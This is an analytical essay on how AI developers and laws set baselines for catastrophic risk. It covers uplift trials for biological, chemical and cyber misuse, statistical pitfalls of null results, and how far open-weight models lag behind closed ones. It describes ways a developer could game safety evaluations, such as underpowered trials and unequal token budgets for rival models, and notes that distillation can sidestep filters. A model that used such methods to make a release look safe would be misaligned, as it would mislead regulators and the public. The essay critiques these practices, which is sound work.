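Anthropic's 2023 footnote excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, but the baseline could still change over time for reasons unconnected with AI. The footnote allowed the company to move a model to a lower safety level later if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available by other means. The baseline in the vaccine example, today's world without newer AI, can change similarly.

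This rule created an awkward incentive, because a company whose model leaked dangerous information would benefit if the same information appeared on an ordinary website. It also treated the spread of dangerous information as a reason for weaker safeguards, when it could equally be a reason for more caution.

The 2026 version gives a date for the comparison in only one place. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can replace the rare human expertise needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

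Suppose one company released a model that replaced the specialists. A team would no longer need to recruit them, so without that footnote, a second company could argue that its own model replaced nobody and did not meet the threshold. The footnote prevents this by excluding the first company's model from the comparison.

Anthropic's threshold for ordinary chemical and biological weapons has no such footnote. It covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, but does not specify what they would have used instead. This wording is from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current in early December.

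For AI research, Anthropic chose a different kind of baseline. One way a model can cross the threshold for automated research is if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is the probable cause. Anthropic measures the doubling partly against the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant help from AI. In July 2026 it clarified that constant or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if that progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without advanced AI tools.

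Anthropic deliberately compares the present with the past for research, but with a world that lacks newer AI for novel weapons. The research threshold is meant to detect the start of a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration, which may not happen if other factors keep cancelling AI's contribution. If a model helped someone develop a weapon, it would not be very reassuring that some unrelated factor had offset that help.

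A developer can set a threshold against a fixed baseline and still use a changing one in its final decision. The Frontier Model Forum described Anthropic's 2025 policy as using the 2023 baseline only to assess risk before safeguards. Anthropic's decision about which safeguards a dangerous model needed could still depend on competitors.

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic has to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own marginal contribution is small. It may still rely on a marginal argument, which it defines as one that keeps in mind the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable for a single company, because it can't make another company withdraw its models, but a government that could regulate all the companies at once would have no reason to accept that description.

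### What the law treats as already available

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

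The definition excludes risk from information that is otherwise "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", but only if it is available "from a source other than a foundation model". The Act defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, with no minimum size. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

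Under the wider term, a developer can't use this exclusion by pointing to a competitor's model that gives out the same information, or to a small open-weight model. If legislators had written "other than a frontier model", any open-weight model below the size limit would have counted as an alternative source, and the exclusion would have grown with every such release.

The exclusion can still grow in other ways, because it has no cutoff date. If a scientist publishes a dangerous protocol in a journal tomorrow, the protocol becomes publicly accessible from a source that isn't a model. AI-written text posted on a website is a harder case. The reader's immediate source is the website, but the information came from a foundation model, and the definition doesn't specify which source counts.

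The exclusion also covers only information, so it offers little help to the developer of a model that attacks a power grid by itself. A model that corrects a novice's laboratory mistakes is a less clear case, because its developer could argue that corrections are information too. The argument would then depend on the meaning of "substantially similar form", which the Act doesn't define. Facts scattered over fifty papers are probably not in a form substantially similar to one correct set of instructions, but a court could disagree.

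Legislators added the exemption by amendment. A California Legislature analysis lists it with other changes that made the bill less demanding, including dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

SB 53 therefore rules out a moving AI baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require developers to keep the risk below any particular level or to use the same baseline in their own rules. The California law requires a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses those thresholds. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

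A developer could thus write a post-AI baseline into its framework without obviously breaking the law, but it would have to describe the result carefully. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The definition doesn't allow a developer to declare its model free of catastrophic risk merely because a competitor's model gave the same help.

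Companies can also keep separate documents for the law and for their own policies, so a baseline in one need not govern decisions made under the other. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes the 2021 baseline for novices, to comply with SB 53. It also keeps its older *Preparedness Framework* and notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its own policy and deals with the statutory definition elsewhere.

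New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to the Californian law. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act contains the same exclusion for public information, again limited to sources other than a foundation model. The act also lets developers set their own thresholds, but they must describe "in detail" how they define and assess those thresholds (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*).

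DWT notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act, whereas the Californian agency's power is not as broad. The New York department might therefore be able to require developers to state their baseline, or even to use a particular one, without a new law.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice that separates "safety mitigations" (Commitment 5) from "security mitigations" (Commitment 6). Williams and colleagues conclude that Commitment 6 appears to let a company assess its security risks relative to open models. They find it less clear whether a company may do the same for safety risks, and think the AI Act itself leaves the question open.

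There is good reason to treat security measures and safety measures differently. Security measures protect a model's weights from theft, and a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. The baseline of freely available models changes over time, but anyone can check it, and the developer doesn't have to guess where people would go if it turned them away. Safety measures affect everyone who uses the developer's product, so if the developer drops them because an open model lacks them, all of its customers are exposed to the less protected model, including the many who would never have downloaded the open one.

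## Measuring uplift over non-AI resources

A developer that claims its model is little better than a search engine can test the claim with a controlled trial, as medical researchers do with drugs. Some people attempt a task with the model, others attempt it without the model, and the researchers compare the results. The word "uplift" does not always refer to this comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model, rather than changes in what people can do.

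### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they first recruit students or professionals with about the right amount of knowledge to stand in for attackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, designed for participants with a little technical training. For the biological part, participants needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have finished a degree in the field.

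The researchers then randomly assign people to two groups, so that neither is likely to start out much more skilled. The control group can use search engines, scientific papers and videos, but no AI. The other group gets all of that plus the model, usually with its safeguards removed.

All participants do the same proxy task, such as writing a plan, answering difficult questions, or doing laboratory work with harmless materials. In a good trial, the graders don't know which group produced which answer. The participants always know whether they have a chatbot, though, so part of the measured effect may come from their expectations of it.

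Researchers can report the result as a difference or as a ratio. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the model group succeed, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. If the figures are 50% and 60%, the difference is the same but the ratio is only 1.2. When a model changes only an attacker's chance of success, the total risk rises by the same ratio, so the ratio is usually more informative for a safety argument. But it is very unstable when successes are rare. If only one person in the control group succeeds, a second success by chance would halve the ratio.

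Many trials grade plans on a points scale instead of counting successes. A plan that scores 60% is not necessarily twice as likely to work as one that scores 30%, because both may contain a mistake that would ruin the attack.

### What a null result can establish

Suppose a trial has 20 people in each group. Four people succeed with the internet alone (20%) and seven succeed with the model (35%). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.48). If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

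The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from −12 to +42 percentage points, or from about 0.6 to 5 as a ratio. The data therefore fit a model that makes attackers less likely to succeed as well as one that makes them about five times as likely to succeed, so they don't show that the model gives no uplift.

Even if the model really doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial of this size would fail to find a significant difference more than two-thirds of the time. With 200 people in each group and the same percentages as before, the confidence interval would narrow to between 6 and 24 points, and the researchers would conclude that the model helps. A developer that treats "no significant difference" as good news therefore has a reason to run small trials.

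An equivalence test removes this incentive. Before the trial, the developer sets a margin, like the δ in Lee and colleagues' template. The developer may claim "little uplift" only if the upper end of the interval falls below that margin. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the trial with 20 people in each group fails, because the upper end of its interval is 42 points. If the true success rate were 20% with or without the model, the developer would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 5 points would require about 1,000 in each group.

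The developer has to choose the margin in advance, because otherwise it could pick a number just above the upper end of the confidence interval after seeing the result. A very large trial can also find a difference that is statistically significant but still within the margin. If 20% of 5,000 people succeeded without the model and 22.5% of another 5,000 succeeded with it, the model would clearly help, but by much less than a margin of 10 points.

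*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that new causal claims meet a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces the risk of reporting an effect that isn't real. In a safety argument, however, missing a real effect is the more dangerous mistake, and a stricter test for uplift makes it more likely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, is more useful here. It recommends that developers make clear what a trial did and didn't have the statistical power to detect.

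### The first trials of planning

The two best-known early studies, from OpenAI and the policy research institute RAND in 2024, found no significant benefit from a language model. OpenAI tested GPT-4. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, and experts rated how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value for the RAND study as 0.64 and note that it covered models as of summer 2023. With 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, so its result is weak evidence of little uplift from those models and no evidence about current ones.

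Anthropic's 2025 planning trial for Claude Opus 4 was also small, but it did find an effect. People with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and Anthropic reports that their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. If the spread of 13 points around each average is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.8. The whole interval is above 1, so the model almost certainly helped people write better plans. But the interval extends well past Anthropic's limit of 2.8, so the trial would have failed an equivalence test with 2.8 as the margin.

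Anthropic took the contrast with RAND's result as a sign of how much models had improved since 2023. That improvement probably explains most of the difference, though the two studies also used different tasks and graders.

Neither study showed whether a better plan would lead to better work in a laboratory. Anthropic had tried to find out in 2024 with a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some without. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so Claude had little room to improve the results. The company then helped pay for a larger and harder trial.

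### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures, and had to work out which materials to use. One group of 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

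The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. This ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial didn't rule out the effect it was designed to detect. The tasks turned out to be so hard that there were very few successes. The researchers later calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

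The same trial is much more reassuring when measured in percentage points. By a rough calculation from the counts, the largest plausible gain is about 7 points, far below the 22 points the researchers had planned for. A developer could have claimed little uplift if it had set a margin of 10 points in advance, but not if it had set a ratio of 2. The ratio matters more if many people are trying to build a weapon. If a model raised each person's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the gain would be only one percentage point, but the number of successful attacks would double.

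The other measures mostly favoured the group with AI. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This gap was just short of statistical significance, but it was wider and significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner, and across four of the tasks a larger share of the group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is the best available estimate for models of that period.

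Results for individual steps were more informative than the overall pass rate. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a much smaller study, had argued for measuring success at many points in a procedure instead of testing for uplift with one yes-or-no result. A developer can still misuse step-by-step results by reporting only the steps where its model helped little.

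The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that advanced models could do.

### The same novices' questions on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result from models of about the same generation. The study gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets for which expert scores were available, novices with AI did better than experts without it.

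The trial had weaknesses. Ten participants answered most of the shorter questions, alternating between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one, and a few people found some of the questions posted online. Still, the trial's design is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

The most likely explanation for the gap between the two studies is that models help more with answering questions about laboratory work than with doing it. Hong and colleagues' participants, including those with AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like, and a novice who reads a wrong answer from a chatbot may not know enough to notice. Because the trials measured different tasks, a developer and its critics could each draw an accurate but different conclusion. The developer could cite only the laboratory trial to argue that mid-2025 models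 gave novices modest help at most with laboratory work, while critics could cite the computer trial to argue that the same models made expert knowledge accessible to novices.

### Trials and expert ratings in 2026

Developers have continued to run small trials on their newest models. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by asking biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons expertise, to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to make. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with the model wrote significantly better protocols than the six with only the internet, but averaged 4.3 critical errors. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

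Every protocol written in the trial had at least one critical error, and the best one from the Mythos Preview group had two. Strictly speaking, the model improved the protocols without raising anyone's chance of success above zero. This is only partly reassuring, because a persistent attacker could find and correct two errors more easily than six.

In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by comparing seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. With only three people in the control group, one unusually weak participant could change the average a great deal. Anthropic also had six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, spend 16 hours designing a defence for a crop against an engineered disease. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, but nobody did it without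 AI, so the trial did not measure the time saved.

Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included a specialist in plant disease, and Anthropic treated this as its strongest sign that the model could replace rare expertise. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With so few teams, the ranking can easily change by chance.

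Anthropic relied heavily on experts' opinions to decide whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the threshold for models that can replace rare specialists in developing new weapons. The experts worked with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, and Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold.

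Experts giving such a rating compare working with the model to how they imagine working without it, so the rating is a judgement about uplift, not a measurement. Most participants used an earlier version of the model that occasionally refused or underperformed, which Anthropic said modestly reduced its confidence. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross the threshold, but objected that the decision relied on the subjective views of very few people and that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

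Gupta and colleagues had far more participants in their Amazon study, in which 527 people planned attacks with one of the four kinds of weapon. Participants used either a model that Amazon had not yet released or only the internet. One group first wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help, so the researchers could measure the model's effect on both new and existing plans. Experts graded all the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

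The researchers decided in advance that they would find "material uplift" only if the model improved some score by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and in a further test the new version no longer exceeded the threshold.

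Choosing a minimum effect beforehand is better than testing for significance alone, but the rule still puts the burden of proof on the wrong side for a safety case. A model fails only if there is convincing evidence of a large effect, so a noisy result counts as a pass. An equivalence test would require convincing evidence that the effect is below 10% of the scale. The study had only about 45 people in each group for each weapon, and it made each test stricter to correct for the large number of scores, so it could have missed effects above the 10% line. Its finding of no material uplift for biological weapons therefore doesn't show that uplift was small.

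### Models that outrun the trials

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and participants with AI received them in the seventh and eighth weeks. By late 2026, the models most of these participants had used were several generations old.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The researchers said they can't simply repeat a trial when a new model comes out, as they could with a set of test questions, because they would have to recruit new participants. A company can also change a model during a trial without telling anyone. One researcher preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests.

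These delays weaken null results more than positive ones. A model that gives people a lot of help will probably have a successor that does too, but the successor to a model that gives little help may still give a great deal. A developer therefore can't rely for long on an old trial that found no uplift.

People also get better at using AI. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed distinguished between how much a model helps people today and how much it would help them after a few years of practice. An ordinary trial measures only how much it helps today, but a decision to release a model, especially one with open weights, also depends on how much it would help later.

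There is good evidence that participants get less out of models than they could. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who used models, so some people were making the answers worse. In Anthropic's protocol trial, Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to it, despite four hours of training. Anthropic sensibly pairs biologists with experts in using AI, since a serious attacker would have time to learn to use it well.

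Other features of a trial can exaggerate the danger. Participants usually get a model without safeguards, and those in the laboratory trial also got free equipment and materials. These errors don't reliably cancel out. A trial tests only one route to an attack, and as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed, finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

### Control groups that use AI

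Control-group participants in an uplift trial can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas those in a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may use chatbots after hours, particularly if the researchers pay a bonus for good results. They may also use AI without meaning to, because ordinary search engines now put AI-written answers above the links.

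Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% succeed with it, so the true ratio is 3. If a quarter of the control group secretly use AI, 15% of that group will succeed, and the measured ratio will fall to 2. Such cheating usually makes the model look less helpful than it is, which favours a developer that wants to show little uplift.

Hong and colleagues took strong precautions against unauthorised AI use. They supplied the computers, blocked AI tools and AI search summaries on both the devices and the network, and asked participants afterwards whether they had broken the rules. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told the control group to use a search setting that hides AI summaries. They also recorded all model use on their own platform,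 but could not rule out use elsewhere.

Strict blocking creates a different problem as people come to depend on AI. Someone who has used a chatbot for every difficult question since school may be worse at searching the internet than a person of the same ability was in 2021. If researchers take the chatbot away, the control group will do badly partly because it lacks practice, and the model will look more helpful than it would have a few years earlier. If they let the control group use current search engines, including their AI summaries, the trial will measure only what one AI system adds to another, rather than uplift over non-AI resources.

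## Comparing a new model with models already released

A developer whose model clearly helps people more than a search engine does can still argue that the model adds little to the AI models people already have. The developer can test this without recruiting volunteers by giving every model the same test and comparing the scores, and can repeat the comparison whenever a new model appears.

### How the comparison works

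The developer first chooses the comparison models. For an argument about availability, these should be the most capable models an attacker could get, usually the best open-weight ones. The developer then has to elicit each model, which means getting the best performance an attacker could get from it. Finally, it runs the same tests on all of them under the same conditions and decides whether the remaining gap is small enough to ignore.

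In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar method to measure how far open-weight models trailed closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a data analyst and the hardest to someone with ten years in cybersecurity. Every model had five attempts at each task and the same limit on how much text it could process. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came out in June and did about as well as the best closed models from February.

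AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it didn't know how to attack or because it couldn't keep a long project going.

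Unlike AISI, a developer has its own model to release, so it should design the test to err toward overestimating that model or underestimating the others. If the gap still looks small, the real gap is probably smaller. The opposite errors can make a dangerous release look safe.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether an attacker could train the larger model further until it reached "High", the level of danger at which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires special safeguards. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

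To estimate what attackers could do with gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High capability in both areas. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level.

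This is an inability argument based on a comparison. If o3 is below OpenAI's High threshold and gpt-oss is less capable than o3, then gpt-oss is below the threshold too. The argument works only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly, and o3 was a close call. According to METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA was especially important to whether OpenAI would rate a model High.

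OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because at least one existing open model scored close to it on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues were slightly more cautious, saying that gpt-oss may marginally increase biological capabilities but does not substantially advance the frontier.

OpenAI made this comparison stricter than it had to by testing a specially trained version of its own model against the default performance of other open models. An attacker could give those models extra training too, so the real gap was probably smaller than the one OpenAI measured.

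On the other hand, OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with a different open model on each test. If one open model matches gpt-oss at planning an experiment and another matches it at finding mistakes, no single model is as useful as gpt-oss. An attacker could use both, but would have to know which to trust at each step. "Most" also means that gpt-oss was ahead on some tests, and "near" is vague without a stated margin, such as the δ in Lee and colleagues' template.

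OpenAI asked about the open-model frontier only for biology. For cyberattacks, its case depended on the comparison with o3. Later tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggest that an availability argument would have been harder to make for cyberattacks. On two sets of cyber tasks, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and 49.5, while DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model released ten weeks earlier, scored 36.0 and 35.5.

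The published conclusion also became stronger. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. In the version for a 2026 conference, they wrote that the results had led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". That may well be true, but testing a model doesn't show how many people would use it for an attack.

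### What the outside reviewers could check

METR's job was to help OpenAI test gpt-oss properly, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. A nondisclosure agreement also required METR to get OpenAI's approval for the published review. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI did have it remove a reference to differences between a confidential draft and the final paper.

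METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI fully carried out five of the six that METR considered urgent. For instance, it fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and retested all the models.

The sixth asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it chose them.

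This gap is serious because no one can check the claim that gpt-oss fell below High without knowing where High begins. Outsiders can at least check the claim about other open models by rerunning the tests.

METR also notes that it was not asked about people with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that extensively retrained gpt-oss and then published the improved model. The company might have no bad intentions, but an attacker could start from that model.

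### Meta's Llama and Moonshot's Kimi

Meta defended its open-weight Llama models with a different comparison. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued in an open letter that the starting point should be whether a model can do more harm than information people can quickly find with a search engine. Meta could hardly have argued that an equally capable open model was already available. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that even closed models had first reached the level of the largest Llama 3.1 only 71 days earlier.

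By the time Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its safety policy allowed it to include other companies' models in the comparison as well. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta published no assessment of its newest models against that policy, which didn't require it to publish one. Outsiders therefore can't tell which comparison Meta relied on, if any. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss had gaps, but critics could dispute specific points in it.

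The Chinese company Moonshot took another approach in October 2026, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did this so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

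| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal took the model from about five points above DeepSeek's model to about five points below it. Moonshot was still judging its model by what was already available, but it weakened the model to meet that standard, which a developer that only cites availability does not do. The released version was still far better at exploiting software than Kimi K3.

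Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* at the time that nobody outside the company could check these figures until it published the weights. The company published them on November 4. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

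On AISI's test, then, Kimi K3.1 Pro did extend what freely available models could do. Both results can be right, because Moonshot tested how well the model exploits software flaws and AISI tested whole attacks. A developer that removes capability until its model scores below a rival on one test has evidence only about the skill that test measures.

### How long until an open model catches up

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by five months, a capability that first appears in a closed model in January will appear in an open one around June. A developer that releases a closed model with this capability in July can then argue that anyone could get the same help from an open model that can't be withdrawn, but one that releases in March can't. The developer of the most capable model can never make this argument about capabilities that are new in that model.

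The first developer to publish open weights with a given capability cannot argue that its model adds little risk beyond models already released. The only comparable models are closed, and their owners can still monitor users and cut them off.

Estimates of L have changed a good deal. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on an index that combines many tests of general ability. In May 2026, it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January.

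Raschka made the most recent estimate, on December 3, 2026, using a similar general index. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had a score equal to an open model's to when the open model's weights became public. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. By December 3 it was 93 days, because a month had passed without a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

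Sixty-four days is the shortest wait for any ability that Kimi K3.1 Pro first made available in an open model. Some of these abilities were only slightly beyond those of earlier open models, and closed models may have had them for much longer than 64 days before this release. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, open models are further behind the best models that exist than behind the best ones on sale.

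For cyberattacks, the lag seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, with earlier closed models.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
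| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's estimate had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 before it fell. In July, AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps two closed models had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results matched those of a closed model from June about five months later, which suggests that open models have kept up.

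### Why dangerous capabilities can lag differently

The two kinds of lag can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. On Raschka's general index, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that K3 failed in all 41 attempts to create the most severe kind of exploit, which lets an attacker take control of a target. The most capable models succeeded in an average of 20 of 41 attempts.

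The Decoder offers a possible explanation. A developer can improve its model by training it on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of such help. That model could do well on ordinary tests without learning to write the most serious exploits.

The testers had also switched off the filters on the American models, revealing abilities that ordinary customers can hardly reach. An open model may therefore be far behind a closed model in ability, but much less far behind in how much it can actually help an attacker.

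The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by about 4 to 6 months when the questions were public and 8 to 10 months when they were private, probably because developers can tune their models for questions they have seen. Well-known public tests may therefore understate the lag.

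An open model can also be more capable at a dangerous task than its general scores suggest. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly below DeepSeek's R1-0528, though the difference was well within the margin of error. On CAISI's two cyber tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 6 and 14 points higher. A developer that had used the general index to show that an equivalent model was available would have missed the difference in cyber scores.

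The cyber estimates don't show how long open models take to catch up in biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. A developer that wants to argue that released models already provide similar help with biological weapons needs to compare models on biological tasks.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

Test conditions can change a score as much as months of progress do. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured the length of the cyber tasks a model could complete by how long they would take a human. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the model could process ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million. A developer could therefore make its own model look much less capable than an identical rival by giving the rival a higher token limit.

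Equal budgets don't completely solve the problem, because a team knows how to get good results from its own model and may not know how to set up someone else's. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't optimise its set-up for them. The same error would make a developer's availability argument more cautious, since it makes the alternatives look worse. But AISI uses the comparison to tell defenders how long they have to prepare, and they could have less time than it estimates if the real lag is shorter.

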